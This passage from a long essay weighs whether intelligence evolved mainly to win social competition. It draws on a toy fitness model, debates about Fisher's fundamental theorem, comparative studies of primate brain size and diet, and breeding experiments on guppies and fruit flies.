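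Suppose the reward for being ahead now drops from 0.2 to 0.05, perhaps because food becomes so plentiful that rank hardly matters. A clever animal still wins as many contests as before, but gains less from each. For animals with an ability of 2, a little more ability now lowers fitness, at a rate of 0.15 per unit. Selection reverses, and ability falls until it settles at 0.5. Average fitness rises from 0.8 to almost 0.99.

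Suppose instead that the original reward remains and the animals start using tools, so that each unit of ability also adds 0.1 to fitness through the food that tools bring in, regardless of how clever the others are. Average fitness jumps from 0.8 to 1.0 when tool use begins, then falls to 0.85 as ability rises from 2 to 3. If tools were the only use for ability, it would settle at 1, with an average fitness of 1.05. Social competition therefore still accounts for most of the final level of ability, although tool use set off the latest rise.

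Christiano's argument about AI relies on a change of this general kind having occurred in human evolution. The model shows that such a change is possible, but not that one occurred, because its numbers are invented.

A long period without change is also ambiguous. Once ability has settled at 2, its selection gradient is zero, because the disadvantage of a little more ability exactly cancels the benefit. A biologist who measured selection then would find no pressure towards higher or lower ability, even though intelligence still decided every contest.

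### Does average fitness always rise?

The competition model appears to contradict what Fisher, in 1930, called the fundamental theorem of natural selection: fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. When generations do not overlap, the increase per generation is that variance divided by average fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so selection seems unable to lower average fitness.

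Sotala's moth example fits the theorem exactly. If fitness is the chance that the breeder lets a moth breed, the three groups have fitnesses of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the average is 0.8. The variance is 0.03, so average fitness should rise by 0.03 ÷ 0.8, or 0.0375. If the moths mate at random and the breeder applies the same rules to the next generation, the share that breeds rises by that amount, from 80% to 83.75%.

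But the theorem cannot mean that populations always become more productive. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out that if they did, the sharks and ginkgoes of the Triassic would have multiplied far more slowly than today's, which nobody believes. Kokko also discusses a laboratory experiment that had followed the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* for 73,500 generations. The evolved bacteria generally outnumber their ancestors when the two grow together, but when they grow separately, the evolved populations produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestral ones.

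Kokko resolves the paradox with a numerical example. An ancestral strain and an evolved one start with a million individuals each, in a space that holds two million. After a while the evolved strain has 1,259,260 and the ancestral one 740,740, so the evolved strain has done 1.7 times as well. That 70% advantage is relative to the ancestral strain, so once the ancestral strain has died out, each evolved individual on average only replaces itself.

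Biologists now understand Fisher's theorem to describe only part of the change in average fitness. George Price worked this out in 1972, and Warren Ewens brought it to wider attention in 1989. That part is the change that comes from some genes becoming more common, with each gene's average effect on fitness held at its initial value. Fisher called the rest the deterioration of the environment, which includes the appearance of better competitors. Frank reports that Fisher rejected any broader reading in 1941. Fisher denied ever having discussed how average fitness as a whole evolves, and could not see why Wright kept drawing such a conclusion from the theorem. The older reading survives in *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025), which takes the theorem to imply that mean fitness should not fall in a constant environment, but adds that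 this rule fails under frequency dependence.

Kokko describes a similar division that compares whole populations before and after they evolve. In the competition model, a rare animal with an ability of 2 in a group at the starting level has a fitness of 1.2, while the others have 1. Selection acts on this improvement of 0.2. But when the whole group reaches 2, the change in its companions has lowered the same animal's fitness by 0.4, to 0.8. The total change is 0.2 − 0.4, or −0.2.

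In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Grafen (2020) models the total change in fitness by adding deterioration of the environment, crowding, mutation and selection against extreme values. Such models can predict falling fitness without contradicting Fisher's theorem.

Grafen and Birch disagree about whether the loss of 0.4 counts as an effect of selection. Birch holds that selection caused the loss as well as the gain, because it made the animal's companions tougher rivals by raising their ability, so the part Fisher separated out is only some of what selection does. Grafen replies that selection depends only on current fitnesses, so biologists should measure its immediate effect and treat the consequences as environmental change. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, supports Grafen with an example like the Hawks and Doves. A population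 of selfless individuals has higher average fitness than a selfish one, yet selection moves it towards selfishness, so biologists should predict the direction of evolution from individual advantage, not average fitness.

That is good advice for predicting which traits will spread. But people who hear that selection improves fitness will probably expect animals to leave more young as they evolve, and in the competition model the animals leave fewer. Birch's usage is less likely to mislead people.

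### Are organisms fitness maximisers?

Even if average fitness can fall, each organism might still behave as though it were trying to maximise its own fitness. Ecologists often assume this when they work out, for example, how many eggs a bird should lay. Grafen has tried to give the assumption a mathematical basis in a series of papers he calls the Formal Darwinism project.

Birch's account of the project starts with a set of feasible traits or behaviours. Grafen proves that if every individual already has the best one, selection has no differences in expected fitness to act on, and no feasible alternative would spread if it appeared. Conversely, if expected fitness does not vary and no feasible alternative would spread, every individual has the best one. If individuals differ in fitness, genes associated with higher fitness become more common. The first version of these proofs excluded interactions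 between individuals. A later version includes them, with inclusive fitness as the quantity that organisms appear to maximise.

Birch accepts the proofs but doubts they show that evolution tends to produce such populations and keep them that way, which is what ecologists need. His main counterexample is the gene behind sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have the disease. Where malaria is common, one copy is best, but when both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children have two copies and a quarter have none. A stable population therefore always includes people who do not have the best combination. A population in which everyone had exactly one copy would be perfectly adapted, but the next generation would not be.

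The proofs also do not establish whether a population moves towards the best option at all. In the toxin cycle, every change favours the bacteria doing best at the time, yet the population eventually returns to where it started. Birch compares such cases to rock, paper, scissors, in which each winner beats its immediate rival without being better overall.

Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" partly defends maximisation. A population's genetics may hold it at an imperfect state for a while, like a streetcar at a stop, but new mutations eventually remove the obstacle and it moves on. At the final stop, each individual does as well as it can given what the others do. Birch notes that a population can get there only if the conditions of selection stay the same for long enough, and theory alone cannot establish that they do. It is doubtful that they did for intelligence if its main use was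 outwitting others, because each increase in intelligence changed the opponents that individuals faced.

The competition model reaches such a stop at an ability of 2. Each animal then has the highest fitness it can get, given the ability of the rest, but the group's average fitness is lower than at any earlier stage. So in this model, selection maximises fitness for individuals but not for the group. Smith and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking only which strategies tend to evolve, without claiming that selection maximises fitness under any definition.

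Birch suggests that if a trait is close to the best available, biologists can infer that the conditions for maximisation probably held while it evolved, and then look for independent evidence of those conditions. For intelligence, this would mean asking whether its benefits were steady for long enough, instead of assuming that an animal has as much intelligence as would be good for it.

### A constant criterion or a changing target?

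A reader replied to Sotala that the criterion of selection never changes. Light and dark moths were each favoured when they survived and reproduced better, so survival and reproduction are closer to what selection optimises than any particular colour. The reader thought that the comparison with the breeder fails for the same reason. A breeder can choose a colour at random and then let the moths that match it survive, whereas in the wild it is the environment that is set at random, and the favoured colour depends on which moths survive there.

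The reader also compared evolution to training a program to play the board game Go. A tactic that beats weak opponents stops working once they learn to counter it, but the object of the game stays the same. Sotala answered that the bacteria are different because selection favours making the toxin at one stage and not making it at another, as if the program were rewarded first for winning and later for losing. This answer is weak because making the toxin corresponds to a tactic and leaving descendants corresponds to winning, so the bacteria fit the reader's description quite well. Sotala's better point is that a Go program may come to represent winning as a goal, whereas a bacterium or a moth need not represent any such goal.

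The constant criterion explains why the favoured colour changed with the soot, and it allows predictions about new cases. For example, soot would not have favoured dark wings if birds had hunted moths by smell. A list of the colours that selection has favoured could not support that prediction. Sotala also describes the favoured traits as in some sense chosen at random. This fits the arrival of factories but not the toxin cycle, in which each stage creates the conditions for the next. Nor does it fit the competition model, in which rising ability predictably reduces the benefit of extra ability.

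The particular traits that selection favours change over time, and they explain what a species is like better than the general fact that selection favours leaving descendants. A moth's inherited traits, including its wing colour, reflect what worked for its ancestors. It has no general capacity to do whatever would leave more descendants, so it can't turn its wings black when soot arrives.

The two descriptions are compatible, and Grafen, who defends fitness as the quantity that selection improves, comes close to combining them. Price had complained that Fisher's theorem measures fitness by a shifting standard. Grafen replies that biologists should accept the shifting standard, because a new competitor or disease changes what counts as good design.

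Anyone who claims that evolution favoured intelligence has to specify which organisms they mean. In 2024 the LessWrong writer tailcalled argued that what evolution targets depends on how we weight organisms. If every organism counts equally, microbes dominate by number, and evolution seems mainly to have favoured small, fast-reproducing cells. If organisms count by body mass, plants dominate. Intelligence looks like a major target only if a few lines of animals count most, and choosing those lines because they became intelligent partly assumes the answer. Martin's claim is about primates, so the fair comparison includes the many primates whose brains stayed small.

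## Comparisons between species: social life, diet and brain size

A mouse lemur's brain weighs less than 2 grams, while a chimpanzee's can weigh more than 400. Both primates descend from a common ancestor, so something enlarged the brain far more in one lineage than in the other. To find the cause, biologists have compared living species to see which ways of life are associated with large brains.

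### Six accounts of what intelligence was for

In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that finding food in the wild rarely takes as much intelligence as apes show in the laboratory. He thought other apes were a harder problem, because they have plans of their own and react to what an ape does. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this idea in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), a collection about deception and alliances among primates. On this account, a monkey that can mislead a rival or choose the right ally gets more food and more matings.

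The anthropologist Robin Dunbar emphasises the work of holding a group together. Living in a group protects primates from predators, but members compete for food and need to eat and rest at different times. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) argue in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* that large groups would tend to break up if their members could not coordinate, restrain their impulses and maintain relationships. Dunbar has looked for the effects of these demands mainly in the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, which is important for learning and processing information.

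The biologist Richard Alexander argued that once our ancestors had enough control over food and predators, the main threat to their survival was other humans. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward (2005) developed this into an account of an arms race between coalitions, in which each gain in intelligence in one coalition puts pressure on the others to match it.

Foraging accounts of intelligence start from diet. Fruit and insects are rich in energy but scattered and often seasonal, and some foods come inside shells or tough skins. An animal that remembers where fruit ripens, or works out how to open a nut, eats better. *Primate comparative neuroscience using magnetic resonance imaging* describes a version in which the earliest primates already faced such problems, because they fed on insects, nectar and flowers among the small branches of trees.

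Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart emphasize learning from others. A young orangutan that can watch its mother extract insects from a branch doesn't have to invent the technique. It therefore gains more skills from the same amount of brain tissue, which makes natural selection more likely to favor extra brain tissue.

In *The Mating Mind* (2000), Geoffrey Miller argued that human wit, art and storytelling spread because they attracted mates, as the peacock's tail did.

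| Account | Prediction that sets it apart | Does intelligence pay by outdoing rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Social manipulation | Large-brained species deceive each other and form alliances more often | Yes |
| Group bonding | The neocortex is larger in species with bigger or closer groups, whatever they eat | Not necessarily |
| Competition among humans | Brains grow fastest in humans, after hunger and predators have become lesser threats | Yes |
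| Foraging | Brain size follows diet, whatever the group size | No |
| Learning from others | Species whose young can watch skilled adults are also better at solving problems alone | No |
| Mate choice | Clever individuals attract more or better mates even where cleverness has no other use | Yes |

In all of these accounts except foraging, selection is at least partly social, but in only three does intelligence help an animal outdo its rivals. Learning from others is social, but the skills an animal learns may simply be ways of getting food. In Dunbar's account, a clever monkey benefits because its group holds together, and it need not beat anyone. A link between group size and brain size would therefore not establish Martin's claim that intelligence rose because it helped win social *competition*. Alexander almost reverses Martin's history. He thinks social competition mattered most late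 in human evolution, which is when Martin thinks selection turned to intelligence itself.

*The lemur baseline* points out that hypotheses of this kind can be true at the same time. In the worked example of the monkey troop, ability raised fitness through both rank and foraging.

### Neocortex and group size

Dunbar's *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), the usual starting point, compared 38 genera (groups of closely related species). It used the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Genera that lived in larger groups had higher ratios, but the ratio was not related to the percentage of fruit in their diet.

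The anthropologist Alex DeCasien found these graphs convincing as an undergraduate. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien describes starting to doubt them as a doctoral student after noticing that two later studies contradicted each other. One had found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other in species where several males and several females live and mate together. Both studies presented their results as support for the social brain hypothesis, which predicts larger brains in species with more complex social lives but does not specify which mating system is the most complex. A monogamous animal has few partners to keep track of but may have to coordinate closely with one.

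Comparisons between species can also mislead when some of the species are closely related. Ten species of leaf-eating monkey may all have small brains because they inherited them from one small-brained ancestor. Counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence would then exaggerate the link between eating leaves and having a small brain. Most recent studies therefore use a regression that adjusts for the similarity expected between close relatives, based on the family tree.

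### The case for diet

In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), DeCasien, Williams and Higham applied this method to a much larger sample of 144 species. After they controlled for body size and shared ancestry, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Neither group size, mating system nor social system predicted brain size. According to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), DeCasien still thought that foraging, social life and cognition had probably evolved together, but judged diet the more important factor.

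Later that year, Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, also found that ecological measures predicted brain size better than social ones, using up to 99 species. But their results changed depending on which researchers' published figures they used, even when the species and predictors were the same. They concluded that it is doubtful whether anyone can infer what selection favoured from the behaviour associated with large brains.

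Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared models of brain size across 83 primate species. They scored each model with a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. Lower scores are better, and a gap of more than six points counts as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model. The best ecological model scored −191, better than the best purely social model at −184. Combining the two improved the score only to −192. Adding the length of pregnancy, maximum lifespan and age at weaning made a bigger difference, and the best model overall scored −209.

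In that model, which did include group size, a species with groups twice as large had a brain about 3% larger, other things being equal. However, a model without any social measure scored within two points of it, a gap that Chambers and colleagues treat as too small to show which model is better. Their results therefore favour a role for diet and are compatible with a small role for social life.

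In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) criticize the usual correction for ancestry for assuming that brains adapt instantly. It treats a lineage that recently began eating leaves the same as one that has eaten them for 20 million years. Their model reconstructs when each lineage changed its diet or mating system and lets brain size respond gradually. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together accounted for about a third of the variation in brain size that body weight did not explain.

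Social life mattered a good deal in this analysis. Among species that do not mainly eat leaves, the model compares two mating systems. In one, each male's range overlaps those of several females who live apart. In the other, several males and females live and mate in one group. If both systems had lasted throughout the 73 million years of the primate tree, the model predicts that brains would be three times as large in the second. But a doubling of group size went with a brain 2.7% smaller, an effect that seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives.

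Grabowski and colleagues also interpret the diet result differently. The ancestors of monkeys and apes probably ate fruit, so fruit-eaters may have larger brains than leaf-eaters because leaf-eaters' brains shrank. Digesting leaves requires a large gut, which may leave less energy for the brain. Alternatively, the need to find fruit may have kept brains large, and species that switched to leaves no longer needed such large brains. Only the second explanation implies that intelligence was useful for foraging.

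### Absolute and relative size

Shultz and Dunbar think the studies conflict mainly because they measure different things. They gathered 44 published analyses of primate brains and counted how many found a statistically significant link with each kind of trait.

| Brain measure | Social life | Cognitive tests, innovation and similar behaviour | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
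| Neocortex size | 4 of 6 | 8 of 8 | No studies |
| Absolute brain size | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 2 |
| Brain size relative to body size | 7 of 15 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 7 for eating leaves, 1 of 5 for home range |

Social life correlates well with the brain measures that best predict performance on cognitive tests, while diet correlates well only with relative brain size, which predicts performance poorly. Shultz and Dunbar conclude that diet and the pace of growth limit how large a species' brain can be, while social life explains what the brain is for.

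Their argument resembles the problem of the vanishing gradient, in which adding rank to the regression made ability appear useless. Controlling for body size also changes the question, from which species have the most processing power to which have more brain than is typical for their weight, a measure on which a capuchin outranks a gorilla. Shultz and Dunbar regard the second question as one about the resources needed to grow a brain.

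But if a comparison leaves out body size, anything that goes with a large body will appear to go with intelligence, because absolute brain size largely reflects how big the animal is. In the sample that Grabowski and colleagues used, body weight alone accounted for about 80% of the variation in brain size. The neocortex ratio avoids some of this difficulty, but the necessary measurements exist for far fewer species.

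The counts are also weak evidence. Many of the studies share data, and researchers may not have reported links that were not significant. Counting significant results also ignores the size of the effects. Looking only at the neocortex does not always help the social account either. When Chambers and colleagues analysed the neocortex in 52 primate species, their best model contained diet, home range, lifespan and weaning age, but no social measure. Leaf-eaters had the larger neocortex, which is the opposite of what a foraging account would predict. However, in Shultz and Dunbar's own analysis of the causal links, which used different data, group size was one of the two best predictors of neocortex size.

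They also recorded which of 11 behaviours occur in each of 68 primate genera. Deception, alliances and the policing of fights tended to occur in the same genera as tool use, innovation, social learning and the extraction of hidden food. Large-brained genera did more of all these things. So the main prediction of the manipulation account is correct, but supporters of the foraging account could cite the same species as evidence, which may make the two accounts hard to separate. If one general ability underlies all these behaviours, it could have evolved for any one of them and then been used for the others.

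### Two regions of the prefrontal cortex

Measuring brain regions with different functions might separate the accounts better. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges*, Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024) used scans of 31 brains from 16 primate species to measure two regions near the front. In laboratory studies of humans and macaques, the frontal pole is important for metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is important for working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use. Bouret and colleagues expected the frontal pole to matter for both foraging and social life, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to matter mainly for foraging.

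Out of 11 measures of ecology and social life, the same three gave the best model for the frontal pole, the dorsolateral region and the whole brain. These were body weight, the distance the animals travel each day (a proxy for the difficulty of foraging) and population density (a proxy for social demands). For the frontal pole, the effect of density was 0.38 standard deviations and that of distance was 0.36. For the dorsolateral region, the effect of density was 0.30, which was not statistically significant, and that of distance was 0.35.

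This fits the prediction, but the difference between 0.38 and 0.30 is small for a sample of 16 species. The effect of density on the frontal pole was no longer significant when any one of three particular species was left out. The sizes of the two regions also correlate at 0.99 with whole-brain size, and when Bouret and colleagues added whole-brain size to the models, the other effects disappeared. The study is better evidence that social life and foraging are both associated with brain size than that they shaped different regions.

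### What counts as a complex social life?

Few studies use population density to measure social demands. Most use group size, because field researchers have counted the groups of many species. *How can we use social network analysis to better understand Chimpanzee and Gorilla sociality* observes that researchers still do not fully understand why larger groups should be more complex. A herd can be very large without its members knowing one another. Shultz and Dunbar themselves say that the challenge comes from the competition and differing needs that accompany group size, rather than from group size as such.

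A large society can even reduce the demands on each member. *Shrunken Social Brains?* (Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues, 2021) points out that human brains became smaller in the Neolithic, when people began to live in larger settlements. It also notes that when solitary wasp species became social, the brain regions they use for central processing shrank. Perhaps individuals who can rely on others need to work out less for themselves.

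Testing cognition directly avoids using brain size as a stand-in for it. Macaques are useful for this because some species have strict, aggressive hierarchies and others are much more relaxed. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* reports that the two kinds differed in temperament but performed similarly on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, know or intend. This result is hard to reconcile with any simple prediction of social intelligence from social style.

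Ecological measures have similar problems. Most studies treat home range, the area an animal regularly uses, as ecological. But larger groups need more food and therefore larger ranges. If living in larger groups favours larger brains partly because the animals have more ground to remember, a model that includes home range will underestimate the effect of group size.

Small samples add to these problems. Grabowski and colleagues list 17 earlier studies of primate brains, of which 14 used 45 or fewer species or genera. They also find that different factors matter in different branches of the primate tree. Among lemurs and their relatives, the best model of brain size included whether the animals are active by day, but not diet. Among the monkeys of the Americas, diet and mating system explained 93% of the variation in brain size that body weight did not explain. A study's result can therefore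 depend on which branches make up most of its sample.

### Carnivores, octopuses and other animals

If social life generally favours large brains, the pattern should appear outside primates. Early work found larger brains in social carnivores. However, *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* reports that the trend disappeared when researchers left out the dog family, and that bears have large brains although they are mostly solitary. The paper's own data showed no link between social life and overall brain size, but social species had a relatively larger cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the neocortex. Chambers and colleagues also found no support for the social brain hypothesis in 85 carnivore species.

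Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a stronger test because they have large brains for invertebrates and most have little social life. They typically die after breeding once, give their young little or no care, and often eat each other. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species. Those living on or near the sea floor had larger brains for their body size than those in open water, and species living in shallow water had larger brains than those found only in deep water. Gregarious species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the difference was within the margin of error.

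Basava and colleagues derived their predictions from a mathematical model of learning and registered them in advance. In the model, a larger brain uses more energy but stores more useful knowledge, which the animal can learn from others or discover by trial and error. If copying is accurate, larger brains can evolve along with social learning, as van Schaik and Burkart would expect. But larger brains can also evolve in animals that learn alone, if their surroundings contain enough energy for those that discover how to get it. The shallow sea floor meets that condition better than the open ocean.

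The model predicts a weak, absent or negative link between social life and brain size, so many results would fit it. Squid and cuttlefish also deceive rivals when they compete for mates, so they do face some social competition. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that only animals with complex social groups evolve large brains.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Basava and colleagues cite studies in which solitary reptiles and solitary mole-rats had larger brains than social ones. Among birds, species that live in groups of 5 to 30 had the largest brains for their body size, and among whales and dolphins, species with mid-sized groups did. Bat species with faithful females had larger brains than those with promiscuous females, which would be unexpected if competition for mates enlarged brains. However, a recent meta-analysis that combined comparisons between species, within species and during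 development found an overall positive link between social life and cognition.

### Which came first?

Dunbar's 1992 title describes neocortex size as a *constraint* on group size, meaning that a species can live in large groups only if it already has the brain for it. The social brain hypothesis also requires the reverse effect, in which the advantages of large groups favour individuals with larger brains. Either effect would produce the same correlation between neocortex size and group size. A common cause could produce it too. For example, a move to open ground, where predators are more dangerous, could favour larger groups and separately favour better ways of spotting danger.

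The link between eating fruit and brain size is also open to interpretation. Fruit may favour intelligence because it is hard to find, or it may provide the energy for a large brain that evolved for some other reason. In the second case, diet could predict brain size even if intelligence was useful only for winning social contests.

In the model of social competition, ability settles at 2, where the reward for being ahead of others equals the growing burden of brain tissue. If some species take up a richer diet that halves this burden, and the reward stays the same, their ability settles at 4. Diet would then predict ability perfectly across the species. If social contests were equally intense in all of them, no measure of social life would predict ability, because a factor that is the same in every species cannot explain differences between them.

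There is good evidence that the energy needs of brain tissue help explain differences in brain size across vertebrates. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, studied fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, with 2,580 species in one analysis and 1,059 in another. Species had larger brains for their body size if their newborns were larger and their bodies warmer. A growing brain needs a lot of energy, which parents can supply through the egg or the womb, and a cold brain uses energy less efficiently. Even the birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives have much larger brains than fish with more complex ones, so differences in what intelligence is useful for cannot explain that gap.

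The diet results are therefore weaker evidence against Martin's claim than they first appear, but the evidence for the claim is even weaker. The claim requires social contests to have been almost the only use of intelligence for most of primate history, and no comparison between species supports so exclusive a role. The studies most favourable to social life measure group size or mating system, neither of which can show whether intelligence helped animals win contests or keep a group together. Among primates, the large-brained species also tend to be the ones that use tools and extract hidden food.

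Some researchers have tried to work out the order of events. Shultz and Dunbar argue that stable groups appeared when primates became active by day, whereas only a few lineages, most of them recent, use tools or extract hidden food. They infer that brains first grew to manage social life and that clever foraging came later. Their evidence is reasonable for tools, but remembering where fruit ripens may be much older and would leave no trace. DeCasien suggests that in humans, selection for technical innovation may have come first and social life then made use of the result.

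*Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) uses differences within 31 pairs of primate species to test six possible causal orders for group size, brain size and body size. The only statistically significant order was that larger groups favoured larger brains, which in turn favoured larger bodies. Larger brains also went with more fruit in the diet, at least among monkeys and apes. Dunbar interprets this as fruit making the larger brains possible, and argues that the studies that found no link between group size and brain size had tested what constrains brain size instead of what selected for it.

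The test of causal order assumes that no unmeasured factor affects more than one of the three traits. It also includes only living species, so it cannot show directly which trait changed first. The paper also sorts the pairs into five clusters by their distance from a sloping line, then fits a separate line to each of the larger clusters. The close fit within clusters means little, because sorting points this way would produce closely fitting lines even if the points were random.

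## Breeding experiments and selection measured in living populations

Comparisons between species rarely show which trait changed first, or whether selection acted on intelligence or on a trait that accompanied it. An experimenter who decides which animals breed knows which trait was selected and which changed first. Biologists have run such experiments on small animals that reproduce quickly, mainly guppies and fruit flies.

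### Guppies bred for large brains

A guppy's brain can be weighed only after the fish is dead, so the breeders let each pair produce at least two clutches before killing the parents and weighing their brains. According to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, they began with three stocks of 75 pairs. From each stock they bred one line from the pairs with the largest brains for their body length and another from the pairs with the smallest. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports that the large-brained and small-brained lines differed in relative brain size by 13.6% in the fourth generation. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* gives a difference of 15.4% for the fifth generation, along with an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons.

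After only two generations of selection, the researchers gave females from the large-brained and small-brained lines a learning test (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013, *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*). Each female's tank had a card with two symbols at one end and a card with four at the other, and food always appeared beside the same number. The researchers later showed the cards without food and recorded which way she swam first. Large-brained females chose the correct number more often.

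Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning, because small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, or large-brained fish might have been hungrier or have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no food outside the experiment, so every fish must have eaten. In a separate test of 24 females, large-brained and small-brained fish did not differ significantly in how readily they ate. Untrained females from the same lines also did not differ significantly in which number they preferred. These answers are reasonable, but a test of 24 fish could easily miss a moderate difference in appetite.

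Later tests gave mixed results. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, found that large-brained males learned faster how to get through a maze to a female. But brain size did not predict the learning strategies of 96 seventh-generation females in a task where the rewarded choice kept switching.

The breeders selected fish for brain size regardless of how well they learned, so any improvement in learning was a correlated response to that selection. The experiment shows that learning ability can probably rise in a population even when it does not affect which animals breed, but not what would make larger brains spread.

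Other traits changed too. Large-brained males had more developed sexual traits, and Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found a genetic link between large brains and a "proactive" (roughly, bold and active) personality. Boldness, like motivation, can distort the results of learning tests. Because of these genetic links, female preference for males with showier sexual traits could also enlarge brains, even if intelligence were useless.

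However, the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, so in nature brains would tend to shrink unless some benefit offset these losses. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* suggests that the balance between benefits and drawbacks can differ even between the sexes of one species. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped to develop the idea that brains and guts compete for energy, told National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies. Large brains may have different drawbacks in other species, and she wanted to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

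### Fruit flies that benefited from learning

Breeders have long known that they can improve learning in animals by letting only the best learners reproduce. In nature, where nobody selects animals for learning itself, a good learner leaves more young only if learning helps it do something else and the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery 2003) describes an experiment that came closer to natural conditions.

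Female fruit flies could lay their eggs on two jellies, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies also contained quinine, a bitter substance that the flies avoided. Fresh jellies without quinine then replaced them for two more three-hour periods. The next generation came only from eggs laid in the last period on the fruit that had never been bitter, so a fly that remembered which fruit to avoid contributed more eggs.

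Mery put the quinine in the pineapple jelly in odd-numbered generations and in the orange jelly in even-numbered ones. An inborn preference for orange would have helped in one generation and hurt in the next, so only an ability to learn would have helped in both. Eight populations of about 150 adults went through this selection, while eight control populations received the same treatment without the quinine.

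At first the flies showed no sign of remembering the quinine. From about the 15th generation, flies in the experimental populations consistently laid more of their eggs on the correct fruit than control flies. They learned faster, changing their preference after 45 minutes of exposure to bitter jelly, whereas control flies needed 135 or 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. They also remembered longer, still avoiding the fruit that had been bitter three hours after training, while control flies lost any measurable preference within two hours.

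The improvement extended beyond orange and pineapple. In the 43rd generation, the experimental flies also learned to avoid apple or tomato jelly, which their ancestors had never met in the experiment. Their sense of taste does not seem to explain the difference, because both groups ended up with the same preference after enough training and responded similarly to diluted juice. Mery estimated that by the 23rd generation, learning gave the experimental flies a 15% fitness advantage over the controls under the experiment's rules. Progress slowed after an insecticide accident in the 27th generation, which killed off one experimental and one control population and shrank others. Mery reports results for 51 generations, but most of the change came in the first 20.

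This is mediated selection, since learning helped a fly only by improving its choice of where to lay eggs. The flies did not need to outdo one another socially, so the experiment shows that learning can evolve without social competition. It does not show how often nonsocial routes mattered in primates.

### What learning costs

In the 37th generation, Mery tested whether larvae from the populations that had evolved better learning were worse at competing for food. Ten eggs from an experimental or control population shared a small vial and a limited supply of yeast with ten eggs from a standard white-eyed strain, so Mery could tell the surviving adults apart by eye colour. Larvae from the better-learning populations competed less successfully than larvae from the control populations. The result was the same when Mery crossed populations within each group, so inbreeding is an unlikely explanation.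 The larvae had this disadvantage whether or not they used their ability to learn. Mery also found that using the ability put flies at a further disadvantage.

Selection on other traits can also reduce learning ability. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that young flies from populations bred for long life learned almost 40% less well than normal young flies, though the difference disappeared with age. Selection for learning also shortened life. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies whose ancestors had adapted to poor food were worse learners.

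The drawbacks of faster learning can be small, however. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with unselected wasps and found no difference in lifespan, fat, body size or fertility. The only sign of a drawback was that learning ability gradually declined once the breeders stopped selecting for it.

These disadvantages make it harder to explain a large increase in intelligence purely as a by-product. In the monkey troop example, ability could rise merely because it shared genes with parasite resistance. But if ability itself lowered fitness, the benefit of resistance would have to outweigh that loss, and any new variant that gave resistance without the extra ability would spread faster. A by-product explanation can still hold for a while, but it becomes less plausible when a trait that itself lowers fitness keeps increasing over a long period.

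Male fruit flies normally fight off rivals and court several females. The New York Times (2014) reported on a more direct test of competition, in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki made flies live in monogamous pairs. After a few dozen generations, the males had become worse at learning. The experiment resembles letting monkeys of every rank breed equally. Without competition for mates, learning may have lost much of its benefit while its drawbacks remained.

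The result is some of the best experimental support for the idea behind Martin's claim, though it comes from an insect. Monogamy removes a male's need to choose which females to court as well as his need to compete with rivals, so the experiment does not isolate the value of outwitting rivals. A male that learns not to waste time courting unreceptive females would benefit even if he never met a rival.

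### Magpies with more young

In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the reward for learning, so researchers have to test wild animals and track their breeding to find out whether cognitive ability improves reproductive success in nature.

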